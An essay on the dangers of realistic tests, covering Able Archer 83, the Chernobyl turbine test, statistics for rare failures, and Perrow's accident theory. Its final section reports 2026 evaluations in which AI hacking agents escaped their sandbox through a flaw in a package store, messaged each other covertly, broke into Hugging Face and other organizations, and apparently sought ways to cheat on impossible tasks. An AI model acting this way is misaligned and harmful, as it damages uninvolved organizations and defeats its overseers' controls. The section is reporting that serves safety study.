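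The National Security Archive (2025) called the removal the first known case in which the department had withdrawn declassified documents it had published in the series. The removal grew out of the Archive's lawsuit seeking the original of Perroots's memo from the CIA. A federal judge ruled that the CIA could withhold the memo because it "was not properly involved" in the memo's publication, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024. Neither court ordered the department to remove anything, and the removed pages also contained records unrelated to the case. The department said it was not required to give public notice.

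A 1991 law requires the series to be thorough, accurate and reliable, and an outside advisory committee oversees it. The committee's notes from 2022 to 2025 do not mention the removal, according to *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, Reader Supported News' reprint of the Post's report.

Copies of the pages survive and the Archive has republished them, so historians have lost no information. The pages also cover both sides of the dispute, including the CIA's reply to Perroots, McFarlane's doubts and the editors' judgement that Soviet motives remain unclear. Perroots wrote that it was uncertain how close to war the two sides came, "or even if that was a possibility at all". The removal is therefore poor evidence that the government was hiding proof of a near war, although it makes an already incomplete record harder to trust.

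The Archive also published a CIA study of how the Warsaw Pact expected a nuclear war to begin. The study found that Soviet doctrine strongly favoured a massive first strike once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons, and that the Pershing II missiles gave Moscow another reason to go first. This makes the consequences of a Soviet misjudgement look worse, but it doesn't show that anybody made one. The study also said it was unclear how far Soviet officials had invented the war scare for their own purposes and how far they really feared imminent nuclear war.

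### What people did, believed and were close to doing

The two sides agree on several points. In its 2018 collection of Soviet evidence for the war scare, the National Security Archive conceded that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Miles accepts that Soviet aircraft went on alert, that Soviet leaders feared war by miscalculation, and that important archives are closed. They still disagree about how seriously the officers who ordered the alert took the possibility of an attack, and whether anyone above those officers shared their concern.

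Much of the argument comes from using evidence about one thing to settle another. Jones tends to infer fear from the alert and danger from the fear. Miles tends to infer from the leaders' calm that there was little danger. Anyone who judges a test should establish separately what the observers did, what they believed and what they were close to doing. NORAD's false alarm of 1979 is a useful comparison because its records are better:

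| | NORAD, 9 November 1979 | Able Archer 83 |
|---|---|---|
| What people did | Launched ten fighters and the president's airborne command post | Armed aircraft, halted most flying and made some nuclear preparations |
| What they believed | Some officers doubted the warning within a minute, and they ruled out an attack in less than six | Some commanders could not exclude an attack; no record shows that political leaders expected one |
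| What they were close to doing | Moved no nuclear forces and did not call in the president | No sign of a decision to strike; nobody knows how they would have answered a real American alert |

Actions are the easiest to document, using logs, photographs and intercepts. Evidence of what observers believed has to come from them, preferably from what they wrote at the time, because people asked years later may want to look calm or important. Planners can improve on the record of 1983 by keeping a dated log of foreign reactions during an exercise. If relations allow, they can also ask the other government soon afterwards what alarmed it.

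To judge how close people came to disaster, an investigator has to ask what else would have had to happen first, and how likely that was. For 1983, Torigian asks how much "kindling" was lying around and how strong a "match" the exercise was. On the present evidence, the match was weak. But Perroots's superior had asked whether to make more American aircraft ready, and a real alert at American bases would have been a much stronger match. Even if no Soviet leader was afraid during the exercise, it could still have been a near miss if one reasonable decision by an American general would have frightened them.

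Planners can act before historians settle the matter. The board recommended that analysts set out the competing explanations and compare the risks of acting on each. NATO would have lost little by announcing its next nuclear exercise and moving it away from the November holiday if the Soviet alarm was mostly feigned, and might have prevented a war if the alarm was real. Those steps would have been worth taking even for someone who thought Miles was probably right. A demand that NATO give up its new missiles was different, because meeting it would have been a major loss if the Soviets were only pretending.

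## Setting the conditions of a test: the Chernobyl turbine test programme

On the night of 25–26 April 1986, everyone in the control room of Chernobyl's fourth reactor knew they were running a test. The danger came from the reactor's condition. When the test began, the reactor's power was less than a third of the planned minimum, nearly all the control rods were out of the core, and the emergency cooling system had been off for more than eleven hours. Thirty-six seconds into the test, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded.

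### The gap between a power failure and the diesels

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep pushing water through the core. If Chernobyl lost its electricity supply, diesel generators would take over, but they needed time to start. The designers planned to power the pumps in the meantime with the plant's own turbines. After the steam stopped, a turbine's heavy rotor would keep spinning for a while, and its generator could turn that motion into electricity. Engineers call this the turbine's rundown.

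According to Chornobyl NPP, the plant's operator, the design was for a complete loss of power at the same time as a break in one of the largest cooling pipes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the emergency cooling system had three fast-acting parts. Two used compressed gas to force water into the core, and the third used pumps that ran on electricity from the slowing turbine. Slower parts would take over once the diesel generators were running.

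The rundown was therefore part of a safety system the plant was already supposed to have. But the fourth reactor had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of it, according to a Soviet commission's report in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The commission thought such tests should be done before commercial operation. The reactor would also have been easier to control then, because in this type of reactor extra steam in the core weakened the chain reaction when the fuel was fresh but strengthened it after long operation.

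### Three earlier attempts

Engineers first tried the rundown in 1982, on Chernobyl's third reactor, but the generator could not supply suitable current for long enough. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (Abagyan, Asmolov and colleagues, 1986), written on behalf of the Soviet government, explained that the voltage collapsed long before the rotor had used up its energy. The engineers modified the equipment that controls the generator's magnetic field and tried again in 1984 and 1985. The power still fell too quickly in 1985, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, so they prepared a new voltage regulator for 1986.

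The tests also came to affect more of the reactor's cooling, although the fault the engineers were trying to fix was in the generator. According to the commission's account in the IAEA volume, the slowing turbine powered one main cooling pump on each side of the reactor in 1982 and 1984. The plan for 1985 and 1986 was to power two on each side. From 1984 the programmes also called for disconnecting the emergency cooling system.

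### The written programme and its approval

Dyatlov drew up the 1986 programme. While the reactor was being shut down for routine maintenance, the staff would hold it at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of thermal power, compared with 3,200 at full power. They would run all eight main pumps, four powered by the turbine under test and four by the outside supply, so that four would still be working when the turbine stopped. Then they would cut off the steam to the turbine and record how the generator behaved.

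A button installed for the test would send a simulated signal of a major pipe break to start a diesel generator and the rundown equipment. The emergency cooling system was designed to respond to such a break, and Abagyan and colleagues write that it was disconnected to avoid setting it off by mistake. Unlike NORAD's planners, who had failed to keep simulated data away from live equipment, Chernobyl's planners kept the test signal from triggering the cooling system, but disconnecting it left the reactor without that protection during the test.

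Abagyan and colleagues called the programme's safety section a formality. It required staff to get the shift foreman's permission for switching operations and to follow the plant's ordinary instructions in an emergency. The electrical engineer in charge of the test, who had no special knowledge of reactors, was to notify the duty officer before starting. They mention no reactor reading in their summary at which staff should stop the test.

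They also wrote that the programme lacked the required approval. The later Soviet commission found that the rules at the time did not require the plant's managers to seek outside approval. The plant's chief engineer had authorized disconnecting the emergency cooling, as the IAEA's advisory group confirmed. But the commission thought the test should not have been classed as purely electrical, since it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the reactor's protection. In the commission's view, the programme should have gone to the plant's general designer, the reactor's chief designer, the scientific institute responsible for the reactor and the regulator.

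The classification also affected communication inside the plant. The World Nuclear Association says people regarded the test as a matter for the non-nuclear side, so the test team and the reactor safety staff did not exchange information properly.

According to the commission's report in the IAEA volume, a 1980 study by the designers' institute listed a high flow of cooling water, low power and the withdrawal of too many control rods as conditions that made this type of reactor harder to control. All three were present on the night of the test. The programme called for the extra flow, and a designer who read it could have told the plant how low the power might safely go with eight pumps running.

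### The delay on 25 April

The staff began lowering the power at 1:06 a.m. on 25 April and had halved it by 3:47. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system as planned. At about the same time, the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep generating, and the reactor stayed at half power until 11:10 p.m.

Nobody reconnected the emergency cooling system during those nine hours. According to Abagyan and colleagues, the test was planned to last about four hours with the system off. The IAEA's advisory group concluded that the disconnection did not affect the accident, but saw the long period without emergency cooling as a sign of a lax attitude to safety at the plant.

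The delay also meant that a new shift ran the test. It had taken over at midnight, less than an hour and a half before the test began. On the original timetable, the day shift would have run the test, according to the World Nuclear Association.

### From 720 megawatts to 30

At five past midnight the reactor was at 720 megawatts, within the planned range. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the plan was to take the load off the generator and keep the reactor's power unchanged. Instead, the staff kept reducing it, apparently after a disagreement between two foremen.

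At 12:28 a.m., with the reactor at about 500 megawatts, the operator switched from automatic controls that regulate power in separate regions of the core to one that regulates total power. Power dropped to about 30 megawatts. In 1986 the Soviet government blamed the operator. The later commission could not establish the cause, and Dyatlov told the IAEA's advisers that the control system had not worked properly.

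Xenon-135, a gas that absorbs the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, made it hard to raise the power again. The gas forms over several hours as iodine-135, a product of fission, decays. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, the iodine already in the core keeps turning into xenon, but there are fewer neutrons to destroy it. The xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction, an effect called xenon poisoning. Operators can wait many hours for the xenon to decay, since its half-life is about nine hours, or pull out control rods to compensate.

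The Chernobyl staff pulled out control rods and by about 1 a.m. had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, but they could not get it back to 700. The World Nuclear Association notes that Dyatlov later acknowledged deciding to run the test at the lower power. The previous attempts had come a year or two apart, so calling off the test would probably have meant a long wait for another chance.

The rules were unclear about whether the staff should have raised the power at all. The commission in the IAEA volume found that they could do so after a partial reduction, but that after a short shutdown from less than half power they could do so only if the core had held a reserve of at least 30 control rods beforehand. By Dyatlov's figures, the reserve at midnight was 24. The rules defined a short shutdown as a fall to zero power but did not specify which measure of power to use. For about five minutes,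 one recorder showed no neutron activity while another showed about 30 megawatts of heat. The staff had to leave the reactor off if the neutron reading counted, but could raise the power if the heat reading did.

### A limit that nobody could read in time

That reserve, called the operating reactivity margin, is the amount of absorbing material remaining in the core, expressed as a number of fully inserted control rods. Several partly inserted rods may count as one. The fourth reactor had 211 rods. If the margin fell below 26 rods, the staff needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and at 15 they had to shut the reactor down immediately.

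This was a real abort condition, but the operators had no dial that showed the margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it from thousands of readings. The IAEA's advisers say this took 10 to 15 minutes, while Dyatlov says about five. Either way, if conditions were changing, the result could be out of date when it arrived.

On the morning of 25 April, the computer had already printed a misleadingly low margin of 13.2 rods, because its program left out 12 partly inserted automatic rods. The commission counted running the reactor at that margin as a violation. A Russian-language chapter on the accident, *Ответы на возникшие вопросы* ("Answers to questions that arose"), says the engineer on duty immediately estimated the true figure from a graph. Dyatlov thought the true figure was at least 15, so the staff may not have broken the limit that morning.

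By 11:10 p.m. the worst of the xenon from the half-power run had passed, and the reactivity margin was back to 26 rods. The IAEA's advisers blame both the half-power run and the later fall in power for the state of the reactor, but these figures suggest that the later fall contributed more.

After the power fell, the staff made further changes that used up the margin. At 1:03 and 1:07 a.m. they switched on the seventh and eighth main pumps, as the programme required. More water flowed through the core and less of it turned to steam. Water absorbs more neutrons than steam, so the chain reaction weakened and the staff had to withdraw more control rods. Some pumps also exceeded their permitted flow because the low power reduced resistance in the pipes.

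The pump arrangement was thus riskier at 200 megawatts than at the planned power. The commission in the IAEA volume cited another organization's study, which put the water entering the core only 3°C below boiling. A small rise in power could then produce a lot of extra steam, which would raise the power further. The commission attributed this mainly to the low power and only partly to the pumps.

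Abagyan and colleagues wrote that at 1:22:30 an operator saw a printout showing a margin low enough to require immediate shutdown, and that the staff went ahead anyway. The later commission contradicted this, finding that the computer had stored the data on magnetic tape and that specialists at another plant calculated the margin of eight rods only after the accident. The operators probably knew that the margin was shrinking, but not by how much. They thought the purpose of the margin was to help them spread the power evenly through the core. Nobody had told them that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown could briefly raise the power instead of lowering it. As the withdrawn rods moved in, graphite sections attached below their absorbing parts pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

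At 1:23:04 the staff closed the steam valves and the test began. These are the main departures from the plan or the rules by that time:

| Condition | Plan or rule | What happened | Abort condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 700–1,000 megawatts | 200 megawatts | None; no rule set a minimum |
| Sudden fall in power | Not planned | Fell to 30 megawatts, then staff raised it | Unclear, because the rules did not define a shutdown properly |
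| Operating reactivity margin | More than 15 rods | About 8 rods | Immediate shutdown, but no up-to-date reading |
| Emergency cooling | Off for about 4 hours | Off for more than 11 hours | No known time limit |
| Staff on duty | Day shift | Night shift | None |
| Flow through each pump at low power | At most 7,000 cubic metres an hour | Up to 7,500 in some pumps | A flow limit to protect the pumps |
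| Turbine vibration measurements | In a separate programme | Staff fitted them in before the rundown | None |

If the programme had set a minimum power, the test would have stopped at 12:28 a.m., based on a reading the operators had. For each important condition, a plan needs a permitted range, an instrument that shows the current value quickly enough, and a named person who must stop the test when the value goes outside the range. The plan also needs an expiry time, after which staff restore the safety systems and start the preparations again.

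### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov was severely irradiated that night and later went to prison for his part in the accident. He had strong reasons to defend the programme, but much of what he wrote in Nuclear Engineering International agrees with later findings. He admitted that the safety section looked blank, explaining that the staff had carried out the safety measures in advance and the programme listed them as preparatory work. The rules allowed the chief engineer to disconnect the emergency cooling. Operators often ran eight pumps when testing them after repairs. No rule prohibited low power, and 200 megawatts was enough for the test.

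He conceded that the staff had made one mistake, overlooking the fall in the margin below 15 rods. He thought it unfair to blame them, since they had no suitable instrument and the operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. He concluded that the reactor's design was the only cause of the accident.

He was largely right about the rules. The IAEA's advisers withdrew their 1986 statement that the rules prohibited running below 700 megawatts. The Soviet commission saw nothing wrong with the idea of the test, and thought the programme and the plant's other instructions were enough to run it safely under the planned conditions.

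The staff did not run the test under the planned conditions. Dyatlov's point that 200 megawatts was enough shows only that the generator would give useful measurements, not that the reactor was safe at that power with eight pumps running and so many rods withdrawn. The lack of a prohibition is also weak evidence of safety, because the commission found that the designers had never analysed the reactor's safety at low power. When the rules don't cover an unusual state, a planner should first find out whether anyone has studied it.

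The test also did not require the reactor to keep running after the steam valves closed, because the turbine was then running on its own momentum. Dyatlov says the briefing called for shutting down the reactor at that moment, and he did not know why the foreman waited. Abagyan and colleagues say the staff wanted to be able to repeat the test. Dyatlov believed that an earlier shutdown would only have made the reactor explode 36 seconds sooner. Under the planned conditions, though, it would have shortened the time that the reactor depended on an experimental power supply.

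### Rules on special tests

The IAEA's advisers wrote that when a test cannot go as planned, staff should stop and evaluate any change through a process agreed beforehand. Under the agency's current operating requirements for nuclear plants, revised in 2016, operators must adequately justify any experiment. If existing procedures do not cover a test, the operator must conduct a specific safety review and write a special procedure, then obtain any approval national rules require.

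The main American rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is older than the Chernobyl accident, but the NRC rewrote it in 1999. It covers tests that a plant's official safety analysis does not describe. An operator can run such a test without the NRC's prior approval only if a written evaluation shows that it meets several criteria. For example, the test must not require a change to the technical specifications, the binding operating limits in the plant's licence. It also must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident already analysed, or make a new type of accident possible.

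An American plant would probably have needed the NRC's permission to run the Chernobyl programme as written, because technical specifications normally require emergency cooling to be available while the reactor is at power. Calling the test electrical would not have exempted it, because the rule concerns how a test uses the plant's equipment. The change to 200 megawatts would have required a new evaluation, and nobody could have done one properly in the 55 minutes between the fall in power and the start of the test.

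These rules depend on what the reviewers know. Chernobyl's engineers could have completed an honest evaluation and still missed the danger in the emergency shutdown, because the designers had not explained it to them. An independent reviewer with access to the designers' files would have had a better chance of finding it. The IAEA's advisers believed such a review of the reactor would certainly have exposed its design faults.

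## Deciding whether a realistic test is worth its danger

NORAD's false alarm, Able Archer and the Chernobyl test are famous because something went wrong. A planner can learn from them how a test can cause a disaster, but not how often one does, because tests that end quietly leave few records. Lochbaum notes a similar imbalance at American nuclear plants, where failures are visible but nobody can count the mistakes that careful preparation prevented. Anyone who judges tests by the famous cases alone will therefore overestimate the danger.

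The record of close calls is also incomplete. NORAD did not log false messages from its computers before June 1980, and the Soviet air alert of 1983 stayed secret for years. A planner who assumes that every test without a reported incident was safe will underestimate the danger.

### How many exercises and tests pass quietly

No full count exists of military exercises, or of accidents during them, but the partial counts are large. On average, a multinational exercise begins about every nine days. Vice News reported that NATO planned about 270 exercises for 2015 and that Russia announced 4,000. The Modern War Institute's *How to Train Your Dragon* reports that China has averaged 19.3 exercises a year with other countries since 2017, up from one or two in the early 2000s.

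None of the exercises of 2015 started a war between NATO and Russia, but most of them can't have looked much like preparations for one. European Leadership Network's *Preparing for the Worst* (2015) describes a Russian exercise that March with 80,000 personnel and a NATO one in June with 15,000. Most of Russia's 4,000 exercises that year must have been far smaller, and the fact that a battalion's field training didn't start a war is poor evidence about the danger of rehearsing a nuclear one.

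Exercises can also do harm short of war, and researchers disagree about how often they do. *War Games* (2016) compared the dates of American and South Korean exercises with computer-coded records of North Korea's behaviour and found no systematic escalation around them. Bernhardt and Sukin (2021), in *Joint Military Exercises and Crisis Dynamics on the Korean Peninsula*, used new data and found that North Korea did systematically respond with aggression, such as threats or missile tests, and responded more strongly to more threatening exercises. The two results may be partly compatible, since strong reactions to a few threatening exercises can disappear in an average over all of them. Worldwide data from 1973 to 2003 suggest that joint exercises do not generally escalate conflicts, and that exercises between formal allies make escalation less likely.

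Nuclear plants keep better records of accidents than armies do. In one set of records from American reactors, the overwhelming majority of false shutdowns by the emergency system happened during maintenance or testing. They were a nuisance and strained the equipment, but none was a disaster.

### What a quiet record can prove

Suppose that every test has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, and that the result of one test has no effect on the next. The chance that *n* tests all pass quietly is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long quiet run is unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

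(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

By this rule, 30 quiet exercises are consistent with a risk of up to 10% per exercise, and 300 with a risk of up to 1%. An alliance that holds one exercise a year needs three decades to reach 30. It would need 30,000 quiet exercises to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

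Thirty quiet exercises are consistent with a risk of 10%, but also with one in a million, so the bound is not an estimate of the risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that decision-makers should combine the record with whatever else they know. Their example is a new dye for X-ray scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. Winkler and his colleagues start from the assumption that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one, and estimate the risk to the next patient at 0.022%.

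A planner can do the same with engineering studies or records of similar tests, but the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption when no disaster has happened yet. Winkler and colleagues found that even assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral gave very different results. A planner who starts out confident will remain so after 30 tests without a disaster, so the plan should state the assumption and the reasons for it.

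A deliberately high estimate isn't always cautious either. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 1.8% using the upper bound for the false positive rate, and 5.3% using their best estimate. Likewise, a warning officer who overestimates how many false alarms an exercise produces will be too quick to dismiss a real alarm.

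The arithmetic also depends on the tests being similar and independent, and realistic tests are often neither. Chernobyl's engineers had tried the turbine test three times without an accident. That record would have left room for a risk of up to 63% even if the fourth test had been like the first three, and the fourth took place at a power nobody had planned. Exercises held in calm years likewise provide little evidence about one held during a crisis. If every test relies on the same mistaken belief about the equipment, a long record without accidents may only mean that the conditions that would expose the mistake have not yet come up.

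### Three accidents in ordinary tests

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts were rehearsing a launch inside the Apollo 1 spacecraft, on top of an unfuelled rocket in Florida, when a fire broke out and killed them. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and a lot of combustible material. The review board's report, NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, names an electrical arc near the floor as the most probable cause. The fire raised the cabin pressure, which prevented the crew from opening the inner hatch. Opening all the hatches from outside took about five minutes.

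The board called the test conditions "extremely hazardous", but the organizations in charge had not identified the test as hazardous. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, explains that the launch centre therefore had not applied its usual procedures for hazardous tests. No fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. According to NASA, the only explanation congressional investigators heard was that officials believed they had removed everything that could start a fire. The danger came from the test conditions, as it did at Chernobyl, where the plant had classed the turbine test as electrical.

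On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing a hole in a wall after running new cables through it. They tested the temporary seal for air leaks by holding a candle near it. The NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975) reports that the seal was highly combustible and caught fire. The plant kept the air pressure higher on the workers' side, so the draught carried the fire through the wall. The workers fought the fire where it had started and apparently did not realize that it was spreading on the other side.

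The fire burned for nearly seven hours and disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor and most of those of another, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #98*. The group says that only heroic improvisation prevented a double meltdown. The NRC's account supports this better for the first reactor, where operators lowered the pressure by hand and used pumps meant for other purposes, than for the second, which still had a working system that cooled it for the first hour. Here too, the way people carried out the test made the plant dangerous, and both reactors were running at the time. The NRC afterwards told plants to consider postponing such work until a shutdown, and to assign someone solely to watch for danger, including in neighbouring areas.

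On 4 October 2021 Facebook disconnected itself from the internet for most of the US working day. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to check the spare capacity of the network that joins the company's data centres. The command instead took down every connection in that network (Facebook, 2021). A tool that audits such commands should have stopped it but had a bug. The servers that direct internet users to Facebook were designed to withdraw from service if they lost contact with the data centres, so they all did, although they were still working.

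The same failure disabled many of the tools engineers would have used to find the problem. They had to travel to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. The check itself put the live system into a failed state, so this is another case of harm from the way people ran a test, not from anyone mistaking simulated data for real data. Fred Cohen, a security consultant quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, said that "no single act should have this level of consequence".

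A safety review that covers only tests people already consider dangerous would have missed the candle held to a wall and the check of network capacity, because neither looks dangerous. For every test, reviewers should ask what it is connected to and what would happen if its first step went as badly as possible.

### Do training and safeguards prevent such accidents?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

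Perrow doubted that more safeguards would help, because each one adds another part that can fail or interfere with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons. He added that organizations may hide or misreport close calls to protect their reputations, and so learn little from them. He also doubted that organizations could train for events that nobody had imagined, or that were too dangerous or politically awkward to rehearse.

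Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied what researchers call high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous systems with few serious accidents. These included American air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. In a 1987 article on carriers, they described crews who train constantly, partly because new sailors keep replacing experienced ones. Crew members check each other's work, and even a junior sailor on the flight deck can stop flight operations on seeing a danger.

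Applied to exercises, the two theories lead to different expectations:

| Question | Perrow and Sagan | La Porte, Roberts and Rochlin |
|---|---|---|
| Do frequent exercises make an organization safer? | Only for situations that planners have imagined and are willing to rehearse | Yes, because constant practice maintains skill and teamwork |
| Do extra safeguards make an exercise safer? | They may add new faults or make staff less careful | They let one person catch another's mistake |
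| Why have past exercises gone well? | Luck may have played a large part | Staff have probably learned to run them safely |
| What happens after a close call? | Fear of blame often prevents learning | Staff report the error and correct it |

Facebook's outage supports both. The company had long run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately took a service or a whole data centre offline. It credits them with helping engineers restore services without the surge in traffic causing new crashes. But it had never simulated the loss of the network between its data centres, and some of its own safeguards made the outage worse.

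Preparation is of limited use if it leaves out what to do when something goes wrong. Lochbaum recounts that in 2003, workers at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey were briefed on an unusually slow way of shutting down the reactor, but not on how to respond to problems. A valve opened unexpectedly, and the reactor's power roughly doubled in about 25 seconds. The plant's procedures called for an immediate shutdown, but the workers did not know this and continued with the slow one.

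The two schools also chose their cases differently. Perrow started mostly from accidents, while the Berkeley group started from organizations with good records, so neither had a fair sample. Sagan tried to get around this by choosing American nuclear forces, which had never started a war by accident, and searching their files for close calls, of which he found many. This is strong evidence that the lack of an accidental war had hidden serious trouble, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since defenders of the system can reply that the safeguards kept every close call from becoming a war. La Porte and Rochlin later said they had never claimed good organization could rule out accidents.

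Carrier crews launch and land aircraft many times a day, so they soon discover their mistakes, and most mistakes don't sink the ship. Officers who rehearse nuclear war get no such feedback. The Berkeley group's findings are therefore most useful for tests that an organization can repeat often and at small scale, while Perrow's warnings apply more to rare tests connected to a live system. In those tests, cutting a connection or adding a pause between stages usually reduces the danger more than installing another alarm.

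### The cost of not testing

An organization that avoids a dangerous test leaves in place any hidden fault the test would have found. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had run for more than two years without a proven way to power its pumps while the diesel generators started up.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), written for the NRC, sets out a way to compare the risk a test removes with the risk it adds. It covers routine tests of standby equipment, such as emergency diesel generators. A test lowers the risk to the plant by finding equipment that has failed since the last test, but it also raises the risk because it can disturb the running plant or wear out the equipment. The method measures both effects by the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core, so that a planner can see which is larger.

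Suppose a plant's backup system develops a hidden fault once in ten years on average, and the plant needs the backup once in twenty years. If the backup fails when needed, the result is a disaster. Suppose also that a test always finds the fault, and engineers then repair it.

If the plant tests its backup every five years, the backup is broken about 21% of the time. With yearly tests, that falls to about 5%. Over five years, the chance of needing the backup while it is broken is about 5% on the five-year schedule and 1% on the yearly one. The yearly schedule lowers the risk by about four percentage points but adds four tests, so it is worthwhile only if each extra test has less than about a 1% chance of causing an equally bad disaster. By the rule of 3/*n*, the plant would need about 300 tests without a disaster to establish that from its record alone, which would take 300 years at one test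 a year. It therefore has to rely mainly on engineering analysis and on limiting what the test can damage.

The NRC faced this kind of choice in 1983, when owners of Westinghouse-built reactors proposed changing how they tested their emergency shutdown systems. According to the NRC's *Issue 112*, the changes would cause fewer accidental shutdowns but make the system slightly less dependable and raise the risk of a meltdown after a failed shutdown. The NRC accepted the owners' analysis with limitations.

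The benefit of a test also depends on whether anyone will act on the result. If a government would keep the same war plan whatever an exercise revealed, the planner should not count finding faults as a benefit. The exercise can still train people, but a safer one might train them just as well.

### Testing on a copy

Testing a copy or simulator can provide much of the same information without the danger. After the Apollo 1 fire in January 1967, NASA set fire to a full-scale model of the spacecraft, and the result closely matched the real fire. The review board recommended such tests to determine the risk of fire in future spacecraft. If engineers had burned an empty model before the accident, they would probably have learned how quickly fire spread in pure oxygen.

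Copies also make a test easier to repeat. A crew can run a procedure on a simulator 300 times in a few months, while 300 runs of a yearly live exercise would take three centuries. But the resulting bound of 1% applies to the real system only so far as the simulator behaves like it, and the people who build a simulator can't include a fault they don't know about. A simulator based on what Chernobyl's operators had been told about their reactor would not have shown an explosion when they pressed the shutdown button.

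People may also behave differently on a copy of a system than on the real one. Before a turbine valve test at the Millstone plant in Connecticut in 2011, workers practised several times on a control-room simulator, each with a colleague checking every step. In the real test, a worker turned three switches the wrong way and the colleagues missed it. More mistakes followed, and the reactor's power rose uncontrollably by nearly 8%. Lochbaum points out that nobody made a mistake during the rehearsals, so the checkers never practised catching one. He suggests that instructors should have told workers to reach for the wrong switch on purpose.

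Planners can answer some questions only by testing the live system. Facebook can't easily build a second worldwide network to practise on, and a simulated crisis can't fully reproduce how a rival government will react. Planners can still use a copy or simulation first to find the obvious faults and rehearse stopping the test, then run the smallest live test that could answer the remaining questions. Facebook, for example, could disconnect one region before attempting anything that affects the whole network. A rehearsal of nuclear war is harder to scale down because a rival may react to even a small part of it.

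## Testing AI systems: the 2026 evaluations that reached real organizations

AI developers usually test new systems in isolated computer environments, where a mistake should harm nobody. In 2026, AI systems in several such tests broke into the computers of real organizations. Unlike the simulated attack that appeared by mistake on NORAD's screens in 1979, which could do nothing by itself, these systems could act, and they kept looking for ways to finish their tasks.

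The tests were evaluations of hacking ability. An evaluation measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. Testers gave an agent (an AI model that uses software tools to work through many steps on its own) a target to break into. They wanted to know before release how much the model could help a criminal. To measure its full ability, they switched off the filters that block hacking in public versions. Most then relied on a "sandbox", a computing environment sealed off from other systems, to prevent harm.

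### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents had no direct internet access but could get the software packages they needed from an internal store instead of outside sites. OpenAI also intended each agent to work alone.

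Agents got past both boundaries. They found a previously unknown flaw in the package store, reached the internet through it, and used the store to leave each other messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two of the investigators work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They attribute about 95% of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

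Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They took passwords and other credentials, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. They also broke into an application that another company's customer was running, and stored files in a stranger's account at a third company. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

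Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, and some agents had budgets large enough to spend days looking for a way to do it.

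### The warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 8 May an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store. By 26 May other agents had succeeded, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm. Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents, which were using the store to exchange messages and get further into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity made the store unavailable, and OpenAI discovered they had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the known flaw and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again early the next day.

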